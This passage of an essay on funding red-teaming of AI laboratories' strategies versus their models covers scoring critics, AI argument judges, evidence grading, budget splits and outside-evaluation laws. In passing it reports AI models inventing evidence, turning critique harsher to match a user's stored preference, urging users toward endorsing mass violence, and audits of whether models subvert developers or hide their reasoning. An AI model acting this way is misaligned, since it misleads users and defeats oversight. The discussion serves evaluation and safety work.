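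GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* compares that forecast with what happened. GiveWell roughly estimates that the criticism led to about $37 million in new grants and prevented about $20 million in others, in a year when it granted about $340 million in total. Most of the change came from discovering that staff had relied too much on single sources for how many people die of each disease. The usual source greatly understated malaria deaths in Chad, and after checking other sources, GiveWell directed more than $29 million to malaria programmes there.

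Another finding was correct but changed no grants. GiveWell had assumed that only 5–10% of people would get bed nets without the campaigns it paid for. It now thinks that about 25–30% of young children would use nets from other sources, which makes the campaigns 20–25% less cost-effective. The campaigns apparently still looked better than the alternatives. In the example's terms, this warning left the choice the same, though it may affect later grants.

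An organisation can act on criticism when, like GiveWell, it asks for criticism and has money to allocate every year. Many of GiveWell's problems also involved facts that staff could check in surveys. An AI company can't look up whether its rivals will slow down, and it may have asked for criticism mainly to look responsible. GiveWell's record shows that organisations don't always ignore critics, but it is weak evidence of how often AI companies would listen.

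A record of changed decisions measures influence, so it counts harmful changes as much as helpful ones. It is also easy to inflate. The owner of a plan can credit critics with changes that were coming anyway, or count a reworded paragraph as a change. Critics who want a good score can push for many small edits and avoid raising the objection that would force a major rethink. GiveWell also estimated the effects itself and subjectively rated its progress on each of the 14 issues from 0 to 10.

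An AI company could make its record harder to inflate by writing down its plans before the critic reports, then listing what changed and why. A year or two later, someone outside the team would judge whether the new choice looked better than the old one. People could still dispute that judgement, but nobody could alter the record of the original plan.

### Testing critics on questions with answers

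Dated forecasts are one way to tell good critics from weak ones. A critic of the slowdown plan might say there is a 70% chance that at least one leading laboratory will oppose outside inspections before the end of next year. When the date arrives, the company can give the forecast a Brier score of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

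The Brier score rewards honesty. A critic who believes an outcome is 70% likely and says so has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 95% to sound impressive would raise the expected score to 0.27, which is worse.

A company can't reliably tell good critics from weak ones by a few forecasts, though. Suppose the good critic in the earlier example gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right and the weak one 55%. If the company asks each critic ten questions and requires seven correct answers, 88% of good critics will pass, but so will 27% of weak ones. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 14, the figures are 91% and 13%. Listening only to critics who pass raises the average gain from 3.05 to 3.5 with ten questions, and to 3.8 with 20.

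Those gains depend on people who are good at short-term questions being equally good at judging the plan, which they may not be. Forecasts about next year's safety policies or product releases reveal little about how executives would behave in a crisis. Critics can also raise their scores by choosing easy questions, so the company would have to give everyone the same ones. And if a forecast of failure leads the company to abandon its plan, nobody can score that forecast. Still, dated predictions at least expose the kind of confident error that Team B made about Soviet bombers.

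Planting flaws gives quicker results. The company inserts mistakes into half of a set of old plans and asks critics to review them all without telling them which plans were changed. It can then measure h and f almost directly by counting how many planted mistakes each critic finds and how many false alarms each raises on the sound plans.

The unaltered plans are essential, because a critic who objects to everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Critics could also learn what kinds of mistake the testers tend to plant. The bigger limitation is that testers can plant only flaws they have thought of, so the test may favour critics good at finding what Wei Dai would call legible problems.

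GiveWell came close to running this test on AI systems, partly by accident. From May to September 2025, its staff gave AI models research on six areas of grantmaking and asked them to find weaknesses. The documents left out some problems that staff already knew about. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) reports that the AI found several of these, including concerns about how malaria drug programmes were monitored, which a human team had identified over several weeks of intensive work. A proper test would also count the known problems the AI missed.

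About 85% of the AI's critiques were either unlikely to affect GiveWell's conclusions or based on a misunderstanding of its work. The AI sometimes invented evidence, such as focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that it cited to support a plausible worry that free chlorine dispensers make officials less likely to invest in piped water. By December 2025, staff had the informal impression that about 30% of critiques were relevant.

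The AI's low accuracy was tolerable because each report took only about 75 minutes of staff time. If a report contains 15 critiques and 15% are useful, staff get a useful one for roughly every half hour of work. GiveWell doesn't report what a researcher could find in the same 75 minutes without the AI, which would be a fair comparison. The AI did better in areas where staff had read less of the research, and it rarely found anything new about bed nets, which staff had studied for years. This fits the idea that criticism is more valuable for plans that few people have already examined.

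The case also weakens the claim that unproven critics deserve little attention. GiveWell didn't have to decide how far to trust the AI, because staff could investigate each objection themselves. Similarly, if a critic says a laboratory's shutdown procedure won't work, the laboratory can test it with a drill, and the critic's reputation then matters little. Reputation matters most for claims nobody can check in time, such as a prediction that the second-placed laboratory would try to overtake the leader.

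### Feedback from other reviewers

Critics who never see the outcome of a plan can still get feedback on their arguments. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) asked whether experts can judge objections on questions with no agreed answer, including questions about ethics and AI safety. They think people can often agree that an objection is important and well made even if they disagree about the conclusion.

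Raters score each critique in the dataset from 0 to 1 on several qualities. Centrality is how important the attacked point is to the position, and strength is how successfully the critique attacks it. Raters also judge correctness, clarity, how much of the text is irrelevant, and whether the critique sticks to one issue, and then give an overall rating. An objection that the slowdown plan misstates an inspector's salary could be correct and clear but would score close to zero on centrality. An objection that a rival would exploit the pause would be highly central, but raters would disagree about its strength.

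Cooper and colleagues had four to six people independently rate each of 52 critiques. The raters then spent seven or eight hours discussing their disagreements, and were told not to change a rating just because others disagreed. On the researchers' measure of error, individual ratings were 0.08 to 0.13 away from the final average before discussion and 0.06 to 0.07 away afterward. Only three large disagreements remained. Most of the hardest disagreements in the dataset were about what a text meant, so a company would probably get better reviews if it stated its plan's assumptions clearly.

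This is surprisingly strong agreement for subjects like these, but it doesn't show that the raters were right. They were a small group who worked together, and people with similar views may share mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. A critic who knew the raters could write to suit their tastes, and reviewers who are paid for agreeing could guess what the others will say.

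Agreement is most useful when reviewers make their mistakes independently. Suppose the company in the earlier example hires two critics, each equally likely to be good or weak, and switches to the fallback only if both give a warning. The average gain is 5.2, compared with 4.4 from one critic whose quality it could find out. But if the second critic repeats the first, the gain stays at 3.05. For strategy red-teaming, this is a strong reason to hire critics with different backgrounds and have them write down their views before they talk.

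The evidence on whether critics improve without clear feedback comes from AI models, not people. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) accept part of the sceptic's claim. They note that AI systems are typically worse at tasks nobody can verify, because training depends heavily on reliable feedback. Their index combines three tests: how closely a model's ratings of arguments match experts' ratings, whether its beliefs are logically consistent, and how well it answers questions in decision theory. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024. The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, and they think the highest achievable score is about 91.

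So weak feedback may slow improvement without preventing it, at least for AI. The result doesn't show that human critics improve, and the models may have improved mainly through training on other tasks.

The consistency test would also be easy to use on human critics. A critic who gives a 30% chance that rivals will slow down, and a 40% chance that they will slow down and accept inspections, must have made a mistake, because the second outcome requires the first. Checking this takes minutes and doesn't require knowing what rivals will do. But a critic can pass with estimates that are consistent but wrong, or by giving 50% for both outcomes.

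### Persuasive but wrong

The claim about persuasive writing may be the most damaging, because persuasion can make criticism harmful on balance. In the earlier example, the company loses 2.7 on average when it acts on a weak critic's warnings. Suppose good and weak critics are equally common, but weak ones write better, so the company acts on all of their warnings and only half of those from good critics. The average gain from hiring a critic then falls from 3.05 to 0.85. If the company acted only on the weak critics' warnings, it would lose 1.35 on average.

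One objection in the dataset is persuasive but mistaken. It targets an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise is only a claim about what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim enters through the second premise, because if all her beliefs are true, then so are her beliefs about what people ought to do. Three experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, while the AI model Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it excellent.

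A company that used this model to choose between critics would have rewarded the wrong one. Newer models judge arguments better, but several 2026 studies give reasons for caution. *The Memory Trap* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on a sound business argument. The model asserted a flaw in none of ten runs without saved notes about the user, and in all ten when notes recorded that the user wanted harsh criticism. Without the notes, it praised one step in the argument for rejecting a false choice; with them, it called the same step a straw man. Someone who asks an AI critic to be ruthless may get objections even if the plan is sound.

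Drucker and Mahowald had language models attack definitions with counterexamples and then repair the definitions, over thousands of rounds. Experts judged many of the counterexamples invalid. *ArgBench* (2026) found that models had particular trouble judging the quality of arguments and reasoning about them. Its detailed error analysis covered fairly small models, however, so the best current systems may do considerably better.

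Even a high score doesn't necessarily show that an AI judge can recognise good criticism. Epoch AI explains that the score for judging arguments is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. It measures agreement with a particular group, and one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all of the 1,461 arguments. Cooper and colleagues warn that in their earlier dataset, critiques written by AI were disproportionately weak, while the long critiques the researchers wrote themselves were almost always strong. An AI judge could get a good score partly by recognising the researchers' style, and a critic could then get high ratings from that judge by imitating it.

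The wording of the judge's instructions matters too. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses the same kind of data, but the original instructions weren't public, so its researchers wrote their own and cautioned that their scores couldn't be compared with the published ones. A company that let critics see the instructions and resubmit until they passed would train them to please the judge.

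Rating correctness separately from clarity and centrality offers some protection against well-written but false objections, because reviewers have to judge whether each objection is true. A company could also ask someone to rewrite all critiques in the same plain style before anyone rates them. Neither method helps if the reviewers don't know enough to spot a false claim.

### Grading the evidence behind a plan

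A company could grade the evidence for each assumption in its plan instead of ranking critics. Janssen proposes six grades for boards considering a major commitment to AI. The last column applies them to the imagined slowdown plan.

| Grade | Evidence for the assumption | How the board should treat it | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented | Current, traceable and relevant | Rely on it unless other evidence contradicts it | The company's contracts allow it to delay a release |
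| Tested | A drill, pilot, simulation, audit or independent review | Treat it as a stronger basis for approval | Staff can stop a training run within an hour |
| Inferred | Similar cases or expert judgement | State the uncertainty explicitly | Rivals will behave like firms in an earlier safety agreement |
| Asserted | Little or none | Don't base a decision on it | Rivals will recognise the danger at the same time |
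| Contradicted | Evidence points the other way | Redesign the plan, reject it or openly accept the risk | Competition law permits the agreement, though the company's lawyers disagree |
| Unknown | Missing, inaccessible or withheld | Treat the gap as a finding | Outsiders can tell whether a rival has really slowed down |

The grades measure how well the company has supported its assumptions. Janssen warns against reading them as probabilities, since an assumption with no evidence behind it can still be true. But the plan depends heavily on assumptions in the bottom three rows, so a board could learn something important from this table without deciding whether the critics are brilliant.

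Janssen would also record an observable event that would show each assumption to be false. For the assumption that rivals will recognise the danger together, this could be a rival's public statement that it considers the warning signs unimportant. Critics could then forecast whether that event will happen by a given date, and the company could score their forecasts.

A plan's owner could manipulate the grades by leaving the weakest assumptions off the list, or by submitting many irrelevant documents to get a grade of "documented". A red team could mark everything "unknown" to avoid being wrong. Janssen's rules address some of these problems. A board committee commissions the work, and managers can correct factual errors but can't soften the findings. Nobody on the red team may have a financial interest in the plan being carried out. These rules wouldn't stop a red team from going easy on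 a company that might hire it again, and Janssen concedes that they can't eliminate the risk of capture.

The method is still untested, and Janssen proposes four ways to test it, each with its own weakness:

- Reviewers could apply the method to AI projects that failed or caused controversy, and see whether it would have exposed the crucial assumptions before approval. Hindsight would make this too easy unless the set also included successful projects and hid the outcomes.
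- Boards could review a strategy with or without the red team's material in a controlled exercise. The proposed comparison covers which assumptions they notice and what conditions they set, so it wouldn't show whether they chose better.
- Independent reviewers could grade the same assumptions to see how often they agree. They could agree and all be wrong.
- A red team could examine a live decision and record whether the findings changed its scope, timing, controls or terms. This has the same problem as any record of changed decisions.

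The cheapest first step would be to compare the grades that different reviewers give. Two reviewers who chose among the six grades at random would agree about 17% of the time. If real reviewers agreed 50% of the time, that would be about 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, since (0.50 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17) ≈ 0.40. A board should care most about which grades reviewers disagree on. It can probably still use the grades if reviewers often disagree about whether an assumption is "documented" or "tested", but if they often disagree about whether one is "inferred" or merely "asserted", the board can't tell from the grade whether it has any evidence to rely on.

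## How should funders and laboratories divide their resources?

Unscored criticism can be worth funding, but its share of a budget should depend on marginal value, the good done by the next dollar. If the next $100,000 would do more good spent on criticising plans than on attacking models, a funder should move it to criticism, and keep moving money until the next dollar does equal good in both places. The resulting shares could be very unequal.

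### What a wrong division would cost

Suppose a funder has a budget of 100 and spends x on red-teaming models and y on red-teaming strategies. Returns are logarithmic, which means that each doubling of spending on one kind of work adds the same amount of value. The weights a and b are the importance of the two kinds of work, and they add up to 1:

value = a ln x + b ln y

The next dollar adds a/x if spent on models and b/y if spent on strategies. These amounts are equal when x and y are in the same proportion as a and b. With weights of 0.90 and 0.10, this means spending 90 on models and 10 on strategies.

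If the funder spends 98 and 2 instead, the next dollar would do about 5.4 times as much good on strategies as on models. Compared with the best division, the funder loses:

0.9 ln(90/98) + 0.1 ln(10/2) ≈ 0.084

Since e^−0.084 is about 0.92, a budget of 92, divided properly, would have achieved the same result, so the funder has wasted about 8%. If the true weights are 0.98 and 0.02 and the funder spends 90 and 10, the waste is about 5%.

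The conclusion that neglecting strategy is the worse mistake would rest on invented weights and on the assumption that nobody criticises plans unless the funder pays. Employees and bloggers already criticise plans for free. The last column below assumes that their criticism is worth as much as the funder could buy for 5.

| True weights (models, strategies) | Funder spends | Budget wasted, no free criticism | Budget wasted, free criticism worth 5 |
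|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 10 | 98 and 2 | 8% | 0.8% |
| 90 and 10 | 94 and 6 | 1.2% | Almost nothing |
| 98 and 2 | 94 and 6 | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| 98 and 2 | 90 and 10 | 5% | 8% |

When outsiders criticize strategy for free, overspending on it becomes a much worse mistake than underspending. If strategy's true weight is only 2%, the funder should spend nothing on it, because the free criticism is already more than enough.

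How quickly returns diminish matters just as much. If value rises with the square root of spending, so that doubling the value takes four times the spending, the best division for weights of 90 and 10 is 98.8% and 1.2% of the budget. The funder who spends 98% and 2% is then almost exactly right. A lopsided budget therefore isn't evidence of a mistake unless someone also knows how quickly returns diminish.

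Although nobody has measured the weights or the curves, a funder can still ask how many of the last batch of successful attacks were new to the developer, and whether the last critique found an unexamined key assumption early enough for the plan's owner to change course. The answers will be rough, but they help estimate what the next dollar would achieve, which total spending doesn't show.

### What laws and company promises already require

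A donation does less good if it pays for something a company would have had to buy anyway. By late 2026, American states had begun to require outside checks on AI companies. These checks mostly cover whether a company follows its safety plan. Much less attention goes to whether the plan would work.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the strictest audit requirement. From 2028, AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models above a set size must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and checks whether it has complied with the law, which includes following its own published safety framework. A developer that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

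But a company can faithfully follow a bad plan. For example, a laboratory whose framework depended on rivals slowing down could presumably pass this audit every year without anyone asking whether those rivals would slow down.

New York may go further. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers must publish safety frameworks from January 2027, and that a new state office will review these frameworks with help from a research centre at Binghamton University. The centre, which has $55 million in donations and capital, will also test AI systems. It isn't clear yet whether the reviewers will challenge a framework's assumptions or only check that it covers the required topics.

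California relies more on the companies. Its 2025 law, SB 53, lets them design their own safety practices and empowers government bodies to verify their claims, as GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains. A second law, signed in September 2026, will let the state designate expert organisations to assess AI systems. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, no company has to hire one. A company that does may pay market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The governor's November recommendations, which aren't law, would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

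Federal requirements are weaker. Tam notes in *United States* that several bills in Congress would require independent audits, but none has passed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and technology executives signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Kumari describes its four layers in *US AI accord*: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports. The accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method.

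Anthropic has drafted a stronger federal bill, summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under the draft, registered evaluators would regularly review each developer as well as its models. The bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, so its net effect on scrutiny would depend on which laws it replaced.

Some company agreements come closer to strategy red-teaming than the laws do. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff now have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. METR had already worked on several reviews of the company's Risk Reports, according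 to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reviewing a Risk Report means judging an argument about how dangerous the models are as well as running tests.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people inside the company for four months to examine four claims:

- Training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
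- Strong tests and red-teaming don't bring out such behaviour.
- The models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These are key assumptions of a safety plan, and Apollo can check them partly by experiment. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the deals fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised.

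None of these laws or agreements clearly requires anyone to ask whether rival laboratories would slow down, or whether a government would order its own laboratory to carry on. Companies will increasingly pay for tests and compliance audits without help from donors, but criticism that addresses these broader questions still depends on voluntary funding.

### What should each payer buy?

Laboratories have both commercial and legal reasons to test their models, because an agent that breaks into another company's network can drive away customers and prompt an investigation. OpenAI has supported outside testing of its models before release since GPT-4. Spending is also growing. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Spread evenly,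 their combined investment would be at least $400 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving committed to all its technical safety, security and field-building work in 2025. The companies may spend less than they forecast.

Laboratories also control the plans that need criticism, and they can make those plans easier to criticize. A small team could do a lot if it had access to the plan, permission to question the staff who would carry it out, and a deadline before executives commit to it. The main drawbacks are delay and the demand on executives' time. But the team depends on the people whose plan it is criticizing, so a laboratory that wants honest criticism should let someone else choose at least some of the critics.

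Governments can compel a company to open its systems and documents, which funding alone can't do, but they don't always use that power. Founders Pledge notes that the British and American testing institutes rely on companies' cooperation, although a June 2026 executive order directs American agencies to test models' hacking abilities before release, with up to 30 days of early access. A law that guarantees access could help more than a large increase in a testing institute's budget.

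Governments also need critics for their own plans, such as how to respond when an AI agent escapes or whether to threaten a rival's data centres. Outsiders can't easily see those plans, so governments have to pay for much of the criticism themselves.

Governments could also have companies pay for outside reviews without choosing the reviewers. Illinois may charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering its new law, and a state could fund reviewers with a similar levy. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly but that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

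Philanthropists should ask what would get funded without them. Suppose a company has an 80% chance of paying for a $100,000 test if a donor doesn't, while a $100,000 programme of criticism has a 20% chance of finding another funder. On average, the donor adds $20,000 of testing or $80,000 of criticism, so the test has to do more than four times as much good per dollar to be the better grant. These numbers are invented too, and they leave out the effects of any money the company saves, which it could spend on other safety work or on making its models more powerful.

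A participant in an online discussion of evaluations made this argument, writing that donors shouldn't pay for what capitalism supplies for free. In this view, donors should fund a test only if there is a strong case that companies wouldn't build it themselves. The same participant worried that every new test on which models score poorly gives companies another target to race towards. Someone who had built eight tests without funding replied that it depends on the test. Training a model to do well on one of them would make it better at deceiving people, while a high score on another would mean that it was better at resisting disinformation.

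This argument is strongest for routine testing, but reviewers who depend on a company for money and access have reasons to go easy on it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture ran a joint business group before Accenture became an evaluator. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a laboratory with which they have other significant business. A philanthropist can pay the salaries of testers whose only other source of funding would be the company.

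There is some evidence that independent testers find problems companies miss. According to Founders Pledge, FAR.AI showed that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, though it refused when asked to do so directly. Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Funding the original work therefore led Google both to reduce the problem and to start testing for it, so another grant for the same test would probably add much less.

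Donors can also pay for tests that are too difficult or too public for a company to bother with. In a 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy offered grants of roughly $200,000 to $5 million because it thought existing tests were too easy to give clear evidence of serious danger, and said it would set a higher bar for profit-making companies. The British and American institutes had already used tests from its previous call to examine two leading models before release, so the tests were useful, though the institutes might have found or built others. Open Philanthropy also wanted researchers to study how anyone could be confident that a high score on a test of dangerous abilities justifies action. Work on that question would help critics of plans as much as testers.

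Additionality also depends on the other donors. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists five principal supporters. If one of them left, the others might replace some of its money, so no supporter can claim a fifth of FAR.AI's results without considering what the others would have given in its absence. A critic with a single small grant is less likely to find a replacement funder. But being the only funder is a poor reason to fund something, since other donors may have considered the work and decided it wasn't good.

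### Four rules for dividing the money

Four rules could help a funder who accepts these arguments set a budget, but each could fail in a different way.

The simplest approach is a protected minimum, such as 5% of the safety budget for strategy criticism. This stops work with countable results from taking every dollar in a busy year. A funder with $5 million would set aside $250,000, enough for ten critiques at $25,000 each. Coefficient Giving, which expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, would set aside at least $50 million, enough for 2,000. There are probably not 2,000 able teams, or that many plans worth criticizing. Grantmakers would then fund weak critics, whose warnings can do harm, or relabel ordinary policy research as red-teaming. A fixed sum suits a large funder better than a fixed share, and the money should roll over if good critics aren't available.

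Organisations could instead require a critique of the plan before they make any commitment that is both large and hard to reverse. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant for Resolution would meet the size condition, and 0.1% of it would pay for six critiques. A laboratory could apply the same rule before changing its safety policy. Illinois will require developers to publish any material change to their frameworks, with a justification, within 30 days. An outside critique written before the change would give the public something to compare with that justification.

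A trigger causes delay, which may be serious when a project has to hire people quickly or a model is ready for release. Managers can also avoid the trigger by splitting one big commitment into several small ones. It also misses some of the most important plans, which are never adopted in a single decision. For example, a company can come to depend on rivals slowing down without anyone approving that plan. An annual review of the assumptions behind existing policies would catch some of these cases, but it would also cover many plans that don't need review.

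Another rule is to pay only for criticism that a named decision-maker has agreed to answer. A funder might require an executive to promise a written reply within 60 days, stating which changes the company will make and why it rejects the others. The board committees in the White House accord would be natural recipients of the criticism. This rule addresses the worry that nobody will read the memo, and it requires little beyond the executive's time.

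However, it gives the company a veto, because an executive who dislikes criticism can refuse to take part. The most reckless company might then get the least scrutiny. The critic's fee also shouldn't depend on the reply, or the company could punish a hostile critic by staying silent. It would be safer to get the company's promise to reply first, pay the critic on delivery, and publish the critique even if no reply comes. If a company won't promise to reply, the funder needs another source of money for the critique, such as the protected minimum.

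Even willing companies want some control over what critics publish. Apollo can't report what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This seems a tolerable compromise, since readers can see the gaps. But the claims that matter most to a critic of strategy, such as whether executives really intend to pause, may be among the hardest to establish without the company's help.

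Finally, a funder can start with small trials and expand what works. It could buy ten critiques for $250,000 and check a year later what had changed. This limits the loss if the low-return view is right. But a few successes may account for most of the value. If only one critique in ten leads to an important improvement, ten trials have a 35% chance of producing none (0.9¹⁰), and the funder would wrongly give up. With 30 trials, that chance falls to about 4%, but the cost rises to $750,000.

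Expanding only the work that shows early results would also favour critics who focus on small details, and would bring back the bias towards work that is easy to count. Funders could reduce this problem by deciding in advance how many trials to run and by asking outside reviewers to judge how important each objection is, whether or not the company acted on it.

These rules work better together than alone. The trigger determines which plans are criticised, the promise of a reply means someone will respond to the critics' work, and the trials help a funder judge how much to spend. The protected minimum is most useful for plans whose owners refuse to cooperate. None of the rules increases the number of good critics. Where good critics are scarce, a funder may do better to pay experienced testers to spend a few months on plans, or to pay a laboratory's former employees, than to announce a large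 new programme.

### Where the two views would agree

Someone convinced by the streetlight argument would set aside money for strategy criticism now, without waiting for a way to score it. Philanthropists would leave routine testing to the companies and spend more on questions no law requires anyone to ask. They would tolerate several years without visible results because they would see giving up too early as the main danger.

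A supporter of the low-return view would keep most of the money in model red-teaming, especially for new models and testers independent of the companies. They would fund criticism only of large commitments whose owners had promised to respond, and would stop funding it if a fair number of trials changed nothing important.

The two sides still disagree about how long to persist, but they could fund much the same work next. Neither has a reason to pay for another thousand familiar attacks on a model that has already resisted them. Both should want tests that could show that a plan's key assumption is false, such as Apollo's work on whether OpenAI would detect a model that was hiding its reasoning. Both could also support a first outside critique of a laboratory's main safety plan, if the critic gets access to the people who would carry out the plan and the executives still have a realistic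 alternative.
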